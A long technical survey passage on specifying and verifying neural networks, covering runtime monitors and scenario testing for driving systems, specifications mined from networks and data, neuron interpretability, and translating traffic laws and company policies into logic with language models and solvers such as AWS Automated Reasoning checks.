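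A monitor doesn't need generated images, but it can only check situations the car encounters. It also needs a correct scene graph. The CARLA simulator can supply one, but on a real road the monitor, like a shield, depends on a perception network.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) does not need a separate list of objects. A network encodes the current image and a reference image of an obstacle as two lists of numbers, and "near the obstacle" means the distance between these lists is small. This makes rules easier to write for systems without a scene graph, but the rules depend on how the network represents obstacles, because the distance is between encodings and not in metres. *MakSafe* (2026) keeps explicit rules about space and time. In its case study, it separates safe from unsafe continuations of the same scene and identifies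 the actions that caused the violation.

### Scenic and tests for sequences of events

Simulated tests can create situations that a monitor would otherwise have to wait for. In *Scenic* (2018), Fremont and Yue introduced a programming language for describing such situations as probability distributions over scenes. About 20 lines of Scenic can describe bumper-to-bumper traffic, and each run produces a different example. The programmer can fix some details and leave others, such as the model and colour of each car, to chance. Later versions of the language also describe behaviour over time, such as a badly parked car pulling out in front of the test car.

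Scenic can also impose strict conditions. For example, the line "require (10 < distance from ego to car1 <= 16)" rejects every scene where the distance is outside that range, so the ten-metre rule would not need a classifier to check that scenes match it. The driving images for RBT4DNN came from CARLA, a simulator that works with Scenic, so engineers could have tested that network on exact simulated scenes. Image generation is more useful where no good simulator exists, but the driving experiments did not test it on real roads.

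Saha and colleagues combined Scenic with SceneFlow rules in a tool called STADA, which works out the different ways a rule's precondition can be met. For example, it splits "A or B" into A alone, B alone, and both. For each case, it writes a Scenic program for the opening scene, plans paths for the vehicles, and adjusts the speed of the other traffic to keep it near the test car. The monitor then checks whether the precondition was met.

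The evaluation covered eight rules and a relaxed version of one of them, using two driving systems, Interfuser and Transfuser++. The nine preconditions had 15 physically possible cases. STADA produced 12 of them with each system, while random traffic produced at most 3, or 5 with ten times as many vehicles. STADA needed only 10 to 12 simulations to exceed the best random-traffic result.

In another comparison, GPT-4 wrote eight Scenic programs from descriptions in ordinary English, and only three compiled. That version of GPT-4 dates from 2023, so current models would probably do much better.

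The missing cases show how hard it is to test a rule when the driving system controls the car. One rule required two vehicles to enter an intersection in the same simulation frame, which lasts a twentieth of a second, and no method achieved this. STADA succeeded after Saha and colleagues replaced "at the next step" with "eventually" in the rule. For another rule, STADA planned paths for overtaking through the opposite lane, but neither driving system followed them, so the tests could not show whether the systems would overtake safely.

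The 80% measures coverage, like DeepXplore's percentages, but it counts situations that a traffic rule describes instead of active neurons. It does not measure how often the driving systems broke the rules, which Saha and colleagues do not report. They ran all their simulations on one map, at noon in clear weather.

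## Specifications mined from a network and its data

The rules for the driving tests came from the Virginia traffic code, but many networks perform tasks that have no written rules. For example, no document defines the shape of a handwritten 1 or the right picture quality for the next four seconds of a video. Several research groups have therefore tried to mine specifications, which means extracting them automatically from the network itself, from labelled data or from older software.

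### Data as specification

Local robustness treats each labelled example as its own specification, requiring every image close enough to a given 1 to be classified as a 1. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, call this approach "data as specification" and show how little it covers. For every two MNIST digits with the same label, they measured the largest difference at any one pixel. In each class, even the closest two images differed by much more than 0.05, the largest ε in the 2021 verification competition.

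Even moving the same 1 left by one pixel produces an image at a distance close to 1, so robustness proofs for every training image would cover practically none of the test images. Larger neighbourhoods don't solve this, because they soon contain images that the network misclassifies. Geng and colleagues show an image that the network classifies as an 8 at a distance of 0.2 from a training image of a 1.

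### Neuron activation patterns

Another way to describe a class is by the states of the neurons inside the network. A ReLU neuron is on if its output is positive and off if its output is zero. A neuron activation pattern marks each neuron as on, off or free, where a free neuron can be in either state. An input follows the pattern if it puts every neuron marked on or off in the marked state.

To mine the pattern for a class, a program runs the network on all training images with that label and counts how often each neuron is on. The user chooses a threshold δ. The program marks a neuron as on if it is on for at least a fraction δ of the images, as off if it is on for at most a fraction 1 − δ, and as free otherwise.

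For example, suppose a network with four ReLU neurons decides whether a picture shows a stop sign. Its score for "stop sign" is h₁ + h₂, its score for "no stop sign" is h₃ + h₄, and the higher score wins. On 1,000 training pictures of stop signs, the counts and the resulting patterns are:

| Neuron | Pictures with neuron on | δ = 1 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1,000 | On | On | On |
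| h₂ | 970 | Free | Free | On |
| h₃ | 5 | Free | Off | Off |
| h₄ | 40 | Free | Free | Off |

With δ = 1, all 1,000 pictures follow the pattern, but h₃ and h₄ are unconstrained and could outweigh the other two neurons. With δ = 0.99, h₄ still could. With δ = 0.95, h₃ and h₄ are zero and h₁ is positive, so the network predicts "stop sign" for every input that follows the pattern, however different it looks from the training pictures. But up to 30 + 5 + 40 = 75 of the training pictures no longer follow the pattern. A lower threshold gives a stricter pattern, which covers fewer inputs but makes the prediction easier to prove.

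Proofs for larger networks require a solver. Geng and colleagues used Marabou, and the patterns simplify the proof because Marabou no longer has to consider two cases for each marked neuron.

### How much the digit patterns cover

Geng and colleagues mined patterns for all ten digits and counted how many of MNIST's 10,000 test images followed them:

| δ | Test images of a 1 that follow the pattern for 1 | All test images that follow their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
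|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 99% | 97% | 208 |
| 0.99 | 84% | 78% | 24 |
| 0.95 | 40% | 29% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 11% | 8% | 0 |

Coverage falls well below δ because the threshold applies to each neuron separately. An image is not covered if even one marked neuron is in the wrong state, and these networks have 1,000 neurons or more.

At δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that the network classifies every possible image that follows the pattern for 1 as a 1. The paper's main figure, that one proven pattern covers 84% of a digit's test images, comes from this result. Proofs around training images cover 0%. The digit 1 has the highest coverage, with the others ranging from 71% to 82%, and the same proof does not work for all of them. For one network, Marabou found an image that follows the pattern for 9 but scores at least as high for 4 as for 9.

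That image comes from an experiment that combines patterns with local robustness. Geng and colleagues took seven images from the 2021 competition for which a small change was known to fool the network, and restricted the solver to changed images that also follow the pattern for the right digit. With δ = 0.99, all seven passed at ε = 0.05 and six passed at ε = 0.3. The pattern excludes the images that fool the network, but they still exist, so the network itself is no more robust than before.

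A single pass through the network shows whether an input follows a pattern, so a running system could treat any input that follows none as suspicious. On the digits, though, this would also flag about 22% of the ordinary test images.

Patterns were less effective on the CIFAR-10 photographs, where no pattern exists at δ = 1. With δ = 0.90, three of seven photographs passed at ε = 0.12, which is about ten times the usual bound. Each check ruled out only one wrong class.

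*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) describes a newer method, which searches for the smallest pattern that still allows a proof. In the stop-sign example, the proof at δ = 0.95 does not require h₂ to be on, so the method could leave h₂ out of the pattern, which would then match up to 30 more training pictures. Two of the method's three variants call a verifier repeatedly to decide which neurons to keep. The third uses adversarial examples to estimate which neurons matter and calls the verifier only at the end, which is faster. The resulting patterns use far fewer neurons than those of Geng and colleagues, and the verified regions can be several orders of magnitude larger.

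### AutoSpec: rules from labelled data

Other methods mine rules about only inputs and outputs, not the network's neurons. *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) does this for networks that help run computer systems. One task is to predict a mobile base station's data throughput from its last four values. AutoSpec trains a decision tree on past measurements and turns each path through the tree into a rule, such as "if the last four values lie in these ranges, the next lies in that range". It discards rules whose output range is too wide to be useful.

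Jin and colleagues judged the rules on data they had held back. Precision is the share of covered data points whose true output obeys the rules. Recall falls when the rules leave data points uncovered, and F1 combines the two measures. They compared AutoSpec with rules written by people and with a simple method that divides the input space into a regular grid:

| Task | Inputs | Source of the rules | Precision | Recall | F1 |
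|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput prediction | 4 | People | 89.6% | 38.9% | 54.2% |
| Throughput prediction | 4 | Grid | 77.6% | 99.5% | 87.2% |
| Throughput prediction | 4 | AutoSpec | 71.9% | 99.97% | 83.6% |
| Detecting network intrusions | 78 | AutoSpec | 99.96% | 100% | 99.98% |
| Identifying 5G radio beams | 4,096 | AutoSpec | 43.2% | 100% | 60.4% |

AutoSpec's rules cover more of the data than rules written by human experts. The experts' rules extend steady trends, for example from 0, 2, 4 and 6 tenths of the maximum to 8 tenths, but most real sequences are less regular. With 78 or more inputs, the experts could not write any rules. However, AutoSpec's low precision is a serious problem for a specification, because even a network that predicted every throughput value perfectly would break the rules on 28% of the covered data points.

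Each rule also comes with a statistical certificate. With 50,000 data points and 95% confidence, a rule's true accuracy should be at most 0.55 percentage points below its measured accuracy. All of AutoSpec's rules met their certificates on new data, even on the radio beams, where precision was only 43.2%. Rules with low precision can meet their certificates because a rule counts as accurate on every data point to which it does not apply. A rule that applies to one data point in 1,000 and is always wrong there is still 99.9% accurate. The certificate also assumes that the rule was fixed in advance, although AutoSpec chose it using the same data.

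Jin and colleagues then checked a small throughput-prediction network against the rules. In one counterexample, the network predicted a sharp drop after throughput had been rising steadily. In another, it predicted a rise after throughput had been falling. Both look like real faults in the network, but the paper does not report how many violations there were or how many resulted from incorrect rules.

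### SpecTRA: rules from older algorithms

Engineers often use a neural network to replace an algorithm that has worked reliably for years. In *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024) derive rules from such algorithms. Their tool, SpecTRA, produced rules for two neural networks, Pensieve, which chooses one of six quality levels for each four-second chunk of a streamed video, and Aurora, which controls how fast a computer sends data over a congested network.

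For video, the two older algorithms were a buffer-based one, which looks mainly at how much video is already waiting to play, and model predictive control, which plans ahead. SpecTRA works in four steps:

1. Record the decisions of both algorithms in many situations.
2. Divide the input space into small boxes and keep those with enough decisions from each algorithm.
3. For each box, list every output that either algorithm chose. Discard the box if the list contains all possible outputs, since it would then forbid nothing.
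4. Combine neighbouring boxes with similar lists into larger ones, each of which becomes a rule.

This method produced 30 rules for Pensieve. For example, the network must choose one of the two lowest quality levels, 300 or 750 kilobits per second, when the buffer holds only 4 to 5 seconds of video and the last three downloads were slow, taking 2.8 to 9.2 seconds each.

Chaudhary and colleagues measured the mined rules' support, the share of recorded decisions to which at least one rule applies, and their confidence, the share of those decisions that follow the rules. On test data, support was 96% for the buffer-based algorithm and 59% for model predictive control, compared with 1% and 7% for rules that experts wrote in 2021. Confidence was about 100% for the buffer-based algorithm and 87% for model predictive control. The rules were derived partly from model predictive control's own behaviour,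 but it still broke them in 13% of the covered decisions because each rule generalises from a limited number of observations.

They also measured Pensieve's behaviour in ordinary use, and then tried to verify each rule with α,β-CROWN:

| Pensieve version | Support | Confidence | Rules proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 13% | 99% | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Medium | 26% | 97% | 2 | 22 | 6 |
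| Large | 21% | 98% | 1 | 28 | 1 |

Pensieve obeyed the rules in nearly all the test cases they covered, more often than model predictive control did, but the verifier refuted most of the rules. Some of the counterexamples may never occur in practice, because each rule restricts only the buffer and three download times. The verifier can combine any observed values of the other inputs, including values that never occur together.

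A separate search found two violations that do look like faults. In the first, Pensieve chose the lowest quality even though the buffer was well filled and only the latest download had been slow. The buffer-based algorithm can choose 1,850 kilobits per second in that situation. In the second, only one chunk was left in the buffer after a slow download, but Pensieve chose the highest quality, 4,300 kilobits per second, which could make the video stall. The buffer-based algorithm chose 300.

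The results for Aurora are much less informative. SpecTRA produced a single rule, which requires the sending rate to increase or decrease under a wide range of conditions. Aurora outputs a real number that is almost never exactly zero, so it satisfies this rule almost automatically. Aurora's confidence was 100%, while the two older algorithms scored about 80%. The verifier timed out on all three versions of the network.

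### Concept rules for an image classifier

Mangal and colleagues used CLIP to check rules about photographs, each comparing two concepts, such as wheels and ears for a truck. They derived the rules from a dataset in which people had labelled 18 attributes in each picture, though experts could also write such rules by hand. An attribute counted as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training pictures had it. Pairing each relevant attribute with each irrelevant one gave 522 rules for ten classes, 72 of them about trucks. The team tried to verify only the rules that held for more than 95% of the training pictures.

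The remaining difficulty was defining the set of inputs. For each class, Mangal and colleagues first drew one large box around the internal values that its pictures produce, and the solver found violations in these boxes. They then used activation patterns to divide the pictures into smaller groups, which gave 11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars. The violations became smaller, but only three boxes satisfied every rule, and each of those contained a single point.

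Many of the violations came from combinations of numbers that no real picture produces, so the team also measured the size of each violation. For trucks, the violation was smallest for the rule "more rectangular than patterned" and large for "wheels more than coloured eyes". Ranking the rules this way can help a developer decide where to look, though it is not a proof. Mangal and colleagues suggest checking the rules on each picture at run time instead, which avoids having to define a set of realistic inputs.

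### The circularity objection

A rule mined from a network describes what the network does, which may not be what it should do. Suppose the five training pictures that switch on h₃ in the stop-sign example show signs covered in stickers, and the network misses all five. Mining with δ = 0.95 treats them as exceptions and marks h₃ as off. The proof then succeeds, but it doesn't cover any sign that switches on h₃, so the specification leaves out the network's fault.

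The objection applies only in part, because mining also uses labels that people supplied. If the network missed most stop signs, the activation pattern shared by pictures of stop signs would usually lead to the output "no stop sign", and the proof would fail. Activation patterns can therefore expose common errors but tend to hide rare ones, which matter most for safety.

Labels can also be wrong. Geng and colleagues show a test image that is labelled 7 but follows a proven pattern for 1. They attribute the conflict to the label, because some such images look ambiguous to people too. They may be correct, but we cannot tell from the proof whether the label or the pattern is right.

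The other sources escape the circularity to different degrees:

- **Measured data** records what really happened, independently of the network. But it must be plentiful and representative, and noise in it becomes noise in the rules. Jin and colleagues also trained their throughput network on the same dataset that produced the rules, so the two may share its gaps.
- **Older algorithms** contain their designers' understanding of the task and years of use have tested them. But they exist only for some tasks, and engineers replace them because they hope the network will do better. A violation may therefore be an improvement, and Chaudhary and colleagues call their rules guidance rather than strict requirements.
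- **Vision-language models** learn their concepts from other data, like a specification network trained separately from the network under test. But they make mistakes of their own, and the method of Mangal and colleagues translates the classifier's internal numbers into CLIP's, so part of the circularity returns.

A person can also review mined rules before anyone relies on them. For the video rules, an engineer can judge whether low quality makes sense when the buffer is nearly empty. An activation pattern is a list of hundreds of neurons, and people can review it only if they can interpret those neurons.

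### What single neurons represent

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons mostly do not mix unrelated concepts, contrary to what most researchers had thought until recently. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job and another 7% have two related ones, counting positive and negative outputs separately. A 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models. The essay presents its claim as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

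Its results on image networks are closer to the patterns of Geng and colleagues. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image classifier, were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture that kept its size and training data the same, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines what each neuron adds to a language model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron has an effect that is easy to describe even though its inputs seem unrelated. It adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026),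 reports that neurons chosen by their apparent meaning generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

These findings make readable patterns more plausible, but the meaning of a neuron depends on how strongly it responds. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used written descriptions of neurons in one language model to predict whether they would fire in a given passage, and were right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. The descriptions worked best for strong responses, which also have most of the influence on the output. An activation pattern does not record strength. A neuron that responds strongly to wheels also counts as "on" when it responds very weakly to something else, so "on" cannot simply be read as "there are wheels", and the meaning of "off"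 is even less clear.

The number of neurons is another obstacle. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open language models need for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Nobody could review a list that long, even if every entry were clear. Minimal patterns may help, since they keep only the neurons that a proof needs.

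A convincing description may not reflect anything the network has learned. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several common methods produce plausible explanations even for untrained networks with random parameters. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. One such test for activation patterns would be to show reviewers patterns from trained and untrained networks and see whether they can tell which ones describe a real class.

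## Traffic rules and company policies translated into logic

Nobody needs to mine rules that people have already written down, as in a traffic code or a refund policy. But solvers and monitors can't work with ordinary English, so someone has to translate the rules into logic first. This step, called formalization, used to require an expert. Language models can now do it in seconds, but their formulas don't always mean the same as the original rules.

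### Two readings of a red light

The rule "when the light turns red, the car must stop" has at least two plausible translations into temporal logic:

- **Formula A:** G(red → stopped). At every step, if the light is red, the car is stationary.
- **Formula B:** G(red → F stopped). At every step, if the light is red, the car is stationary then or at some later step.

A sequence of three steps is enough to separate them:

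| Step | Light | Car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Green | Moving |
| 2 | Red | Moving |
| 3 | Red | Stopped |

This sequence satisfies B because the car stops at step 3, but it breaks A because the car is still moving at step 2. Any sequence that satisfies A also satisfies B, since a car that is stationary now also satisfies "eventually stopped".

Neither formula is a good traffic rule. Braking takes time, so a monitor that used A would report a violation almost every time a light changed in front of a moving car. A car could drive through the red light and still satisfy B by parking ten minutes later. A more sensible rule would be G(red → not entering the junction), but "entering the junction" does not appear in the English sentence.

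### NeuroSTAR

Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NEUROSTAR*, use such sequences to improve translations. Their system, from the team behind the STADA driving tests, works in six steps:

1. Four generators each write a formula, using the rule, a list of permitted terms and a few examples. The generators are two language models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5, each at a low and a high setting for randomness.
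2. A program checks the syntax and the terms, and sends faulty formulas back for correction.
3. Another program turns each formula into an automaton and compares it with the others. It finds the sequences that only this formula accepts, and those that this formula rejects but at least one other accepts.
4. An optimisation program picks a few short sequences that cover as much of each difference as possible.
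5. Kimi K2.5 reads the rule and decides whether it allows each sequence.
6. The generators receive these decisions, the reasons for them and all four formulas, and then write new ones.

The loop ends when all four formulas are equivalent, or when at least three need few corrections and the most central of them is close to another.

If the generators proposed A and B for the red light, step 4 could produce the sequence in the table. The language model would then have to decide whether a car may still be moving just after the light turns red. This is easier than writing a correct formula, but the automata only find the disagreement, so the answer still comes from a language model.

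If all four generators make the same mistake, the loop finds no disagreement and ends with a wrong formula. Saha and colleagues accept this risk because, in their tests, the models agreed on a correct formula much more often than on an incorrect one.

### The benchmarks and the results

Before testing the system, Saha and colleagues checked four existing datasets of English requirements and reference formulas, and removed 48.43% of the items. This figure does not mean that half of the requirements were ambiguous. The 154 removed items fall into three groups:

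- 76 appeared in both the training and the test data of one dataset.
- 60 had an ambiguous order of events. For example, "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2" may or may not allow a visit to AP2 before AP1.
- 18 had a reference formula that was wrong, was always true or always false, or changed its meaning for sequences that end, such as a single drive.

They also reworded seven items in which a word such as "there" could refer to either of two places. The table shows how often each method's formula was equivalent to the reference. AdaRule is an earlier method that learns translation guidelines from training examples. The item counts in all rows except the first were calculated from the published percentages.

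| Dataset | Items | AdaRule | Same models as NeuroSTAR, without the loop | NeuroSTAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot instructions | 98 | 77.6% | 86.2% | 87.8% |
| Robot instructions, unambiguous only | 84 | 88.1% | 93.4% | 96.4% |
| Synthetic patterns | 95 | 78.9% | 76.5% | 75.8% |
| Synthetic patterns, unambiguous only | 49 | 81.6% | 97.4% | 100% |
| SpecNL | 14 | 92.9% | 87.5% | 92.9% |
| LangNL | 17 | 94.1% | 89.7% | 94.1% |

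The paper's main claim is that NeuroSTAR improves on AdaRule by 8 to 18 percentage points, measured on the unambiguous items. Most of that gain does not come from the loop, because the same models with only five examples in the prompt and no loop were already 5 to 16 points ahead of AdaRule on these items and about 3 points behind NeuroSTAR. AdaRule did best on the full set of synthetic patterns, probably because its training examples showed how the dataset's makers read words like "first".

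### Virginia's driving law

Real laws are much harder to translate than the robot instructions. Saha and colleagues tried to translate 108 sections of the Virginia traffic code, which average 273 words, compared with nine for the robot instructions. The four generators' first formulas all had the same meaning for 86.7% of the robot instructions but only 25% of the laws.

The loop reached agreement on 107 sections, but one of the resulting formulas was always true, so no sequence could break it. The other 106 had no reference formulas to compare against. For each one, the researchers took the shortest sequence that broke it and judged whether that sequence also broke the law. It did in 89 cases, or about 84%.

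The researchers acknowledge that this test is weak because it uses only one sequence per law. It also detects only formulas that are too strict. A formula that is merely too weak always passes, because everything it forbids is illegal. Formula B would also pass, because a car that never stops after a red light breaks both the traffic rule and the formula.

The paper's own example has this fault. Under section 46.2-829, drivers must pull over for an approaching emergency vehicle as quickly as conditions permit and stay there until it has passed. In simplified form, NeuroSTAR's translation is:

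G((emergency vehicle approaching ∧ no officer directing traffic) → F(pulled over ∧ (pulled over U vehicle gone)))

Saha and colleagues use the F (eventually) operator to express "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit", but F allows any delay. A driver could ignore the ambulance and pull over ten minutes later. The ambulance would already be gone, so the "until" part would hold at once and the formula would be satisfied. The full version, which also covers an ambulance that never passes, allows the same delay.

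The researchers identify missing vocabulary as the main limit. No list of terms existed for the traffic code, so they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce one with 352 entries. The law on aggressive driving covers speeding, following too closely and ignoring lane markings, among other things. NeuroSTAR reduced it to G(¬ego_aggressive_driving), which means that the car never drives aggressively. A tester can't derive separate tests for speeding and following too closely from this formula, although it isn't wrong. The translations also often lost distances, speeds and named roads because the list had no terms for them. Even a complete list would need grounding, because a monitor has to recognise each term in sensor data.

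### A verifier's verdict as a training reward

NeuroSTAR uses existing language models without training them. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, instead train a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model and use a verifier's result as part of the reward. The model first writes the requirement in a restricted form of English, such as "always, if red, then eventually stopped". A fixed program then turns this into a formula, so any mistake in meaning must come from the first step.

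After ordinary training on about 180,000 examples, the model goes through reinforcement learning with this reward:

reward = α × [the output can be parsed] + β × [the formula is satisfiable and not trivial] − γ × [amount of repair needed]

Each of the first two brackets is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. A formula is satisfiable if some sequence of events obeys it, and trivial if every sequence or none does. The reward doesn't depend on whether the formula matches the requirement. For example, the formula G(red → ¬stopped) would earn the full reward for the red-light rule, even though it forbids the car from stopping at a red light.

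On test requirements from thirteen fields, including aerospace and medical devices, about 86% of the formulas produced passed the verifier's checks, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the reference, so about two thirds of those that passed were wrong. Without the verifier's reward, the share of equivalent formulas fell to 18.2%, a surprisingly large drop because the reward does not depend on what the requirement means.

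Quansah and Bonnah report that 71.6% of errors were formulas that passed the checks but had the wrong meaning. Their overall pass rate implies a higher share, about 81%. In a sample of 100 such errors, the most common fault was wrong grouping, as in (p U q) → r instead of p U (q → r). The second most common was confusing similar operators, such as different versions of "until". The system did better than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which reached about 15% with five examples, but those models date from 2024.

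### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Companies already use formalization to check what their chatbots tell customers. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, made a service for this generally available in August 2025 (*Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, AWS, 2025). *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes how the service works.

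A company first uploads a policy document. The service splits the text into passages, and a language model turns each passage into variables and rules. The service then merges variables with similar meanings and looks for contradictory rules. For example, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives this rule for parental leave:

(isFullTime ∧ tenureMonths > 12) → eligibleForParentalLeave

Each variable has a description that tells the language model how to fill it in. For example, the description of tenureMonths should explain that "2 years" means 24. The service also produces a report that links every rule to the sentences it came from, so that someone at the company can review the result. One 274-page document yielded 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables.

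Now suppose a full-time employee with 18 months of service asks the chatbot about parental leave, and it answers that the employee is eligible. Language models translate this exchange into two premises, isFullTime = true and tenureMonths = 18, and one claim, eligibleForParentalLeave = true. A solver then searches for a case in which the rules and premises hold but the claim is false. None exists, so the answer is valid. With this single rule, the main results are:

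| Result | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The claim follows from the rules and premises | Full-time, 18 months, "you are eligible" |
| Invalid | The claim contradicts them | Full-time, 18 months, "you are not eligible" |
| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false | Full-time, 3 months, "you are eligible" |
| Impossible | The premises contradict each other or the rules | An employee who works for 18 months and also for 3 |
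| Translation ambiguous | The language models translate the text differently | "Can they take leave?", with no sign of who "they" are |
| No translation | The rules have no variables for the text | A question about the weather |

The third example may seem surprising because the rule does not exclude an employee with three months of service. It states only who is eligible, not that everyone else is ineligible. In a revised version of the paper, An, Bayless and colleagues include a nearly identical example whose expected result is "invalid". That result requires reading "employees with 1+ year of service get parental leave" as "only employees with 1+ year". As with the red light, the English sentence allows both readings.

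The solver can find combinations of rules that people and language models overlook. In another example, a senior with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season. The ordinary senior price is $35.75, so a chatbot says the money is not enough. But under the policy, visitors can also buy $15 of credit for $9. Buying the credit reduces the senior discount from 40% to 25% but still lowers the total to $35.34. The solver found this case and returned "satisfiable", while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's answer.

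The result covers only what the service translated into logic. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" may count as valid if no variable records whether the note is fake. The service returns its findings without blocking anything itself, and the company's application then shows the answer, rewrites it or asks the customer for more information.

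### What "99% soundness" means

An and colleagues report a soundness of 99.4%. Unlike the soundness of a verifier, this is a measured rate. They tested 563 question-and-answer pairs three times each, which gave 1,689 decisions. In 1,131 of these the answer was valid, and in 558 it was not. The service approved 169 valid answers and 10 others:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness: decisions that were not wrong approvals | 1 − 10/1,689 | 99.4% |
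| False positive rate: bad answers that it approved | 10/558 | 1.8% |
| Precision: approvals that were right | 169/179 | 94.4% |
| Recall: valid answers that it approved | 169/1,131 | 14.9% |

The service therefore withheld approval from 962 valid answers, or 85% of them. About one approval in 18 was wrong, which matters more to a customer who receives an approved answer. An and colleagues prefer soundness because a company with thousands of daily requests wants to know what share of all requests lead to wrong approvals. But a service that approved nothing would have 100% soundness, and soundness also rises when the chatbot makes fewer mistakes, even if the checker stays the same.

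Low recall is less of a problem if the application can use the service's feedback to revise rejected answers. On policies from six businesses, a language model did this for three rounds, and the share of answers that the service classified as valid rose from 9% to 46%. The same service gave the feedback and checked the revisions, so the increase doesn't prove that the new answers were right.

The main test used translated policies that nobody had corrected. In a small case study of an airline's refund policy, human corrections raised recall from 25% to 45.5% and removed both wrong approvals. However, only about a third of the 62 test cases were new to the people who made the corrections.

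### Why a solver misses a wrong translation

A solver receives the formulas without the original English, but it can still find contradictions between them. In the airline's policy, one translated rule denied a refund to anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated. Another granted a refund to anyone the airline had denied boarding. When a question involved a passenger who met both conditions, the solver reported that the two rules conflicted. The translation had omitted an exception to the first rule that appeared later in the document.

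Suppose the policy grants leave after "at least 12 months", but the translation has tenureMonths > 12 instead of tenureMonths ≥ 12. The rules are still consistent, and the solver will correctly prove that the wrong rule does not guarantee leave to someone with exactly 12 months of service. Finding the mistake requires comparing the rule with the English text. AWS advertises "mathematically rigorous guarantees", but states in its documentation that these cover only the solver's step and that the translation may contain errors.

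*Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) gives a likely example of translation errors limiting a system. Claude Opus 4.7 translated each policy into logic once, and smaller models then extracted the facts from each question. For airline baggage fees, accuracy reached 100%, while the same smaller models got at most 38% right when they read the policy directly. For income tax, however, accuracy was 31% with all four smaller models, which ranged from 8 to 120 billion parameters. If fact extraction were the main problem, the larger models should have done better, so the translated tax rules were probably incomplete. The paper reports gaps in some of its translations. Logic brought no consistent gain on workplace conduct rules, where the hard part is judging the situation.

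### Back-translation

One remedy is to translate the formula back into English and compare the result with the original. *VeriTrans* (2026) does this automatically and lets the user choose how similar the two texts must be. A lower threshold accepts more translations but also more mistakes.

Clark and Katz (2026) point out in *FOL-Proof* that the second translation can preserve an error from the first. If a model wrongly writes "only if" as "if", it may make the reverse mistake when translating back and reproduce the original sentence. Similarly worded sentences can also have different meanings, such as "the car must stop" and "the car must not stop".

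A stricter version turns the new English sentence into a second formula and has a solver compare the two formulas. On simple sentences, this accepted 94.2% of correct translations but rejected only 16% of incorrect ones. On long sentences, it rejected nearly all translations, whether or not they were correct. These tests used small open models from 2024. Stronger models would probably make fewer new mistakes when translating back, but they could still repeat the original mistake.

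### Redundant translation

Amazon's service has three language models translate each answer, and by default all three must agree. The table compares this with weaker settings and with a language model that judges answers directly:

| Method | Bad answers approved, out of 558 | Valid answers approved, out of 1,131 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three translations, all agree | 10 | 169 | 94.4% |
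| Three translations, two agree | 14 | 191 | 93.2% |
| One translation | 27 | 317 | 92.2% |
| Three votes from a language model, all agree | 30 | 366 | 92.4% |

Requiring agreement removed nearly two thirds of the wrong approvals but also almost half of the right ones. With one translation, the solver's approvals were no more reliable than the language-model judge's, though the solver also lists the rules behind each approval.

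If the three models made mistakes independently, they would rarely all make the same one, and almost no wrong approvals should remain. The ten that remained probably come from misreadings the models share or from errors in the policy rules. Translating each answer with three models can't correct the rules, because the service translates the policy separately.

### Generated examples

Concrete cases can expose mistakes that are hard to notice in a formula. *Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers* introduces *Semantic Self-Verification*, in which a language model writes specific examples of what a rule allows or forbids, and a solver checks that the formula agrees with them. If a parental leave rule has a 12-month service threshold, an employee with exactly 12 months of service would expose a confusion between > and ≥, while an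 employee with 18 months would not because 18 satisfies both conditions.

The choice of examples matters, and a model that misinterprets a rule may also generate examples that fit its error. NeuroSTAR selects examples better because it computes sequences on which the candidate formulas differ. Amazon's service uses a solver to generate test cases from the policy rules, and a person can then judge whether each outcome is right.

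### Deterministic semantics

Clark and Katz's tool, FOL-Proof, does the check without a language model. It analyses the sentence with the English Resource Grammar, a large set of grammar rules handwritten by linguists. A fixed program turns each possible reading into a formula, and a solver checks whether the language model's formula is equivalent to one of them.

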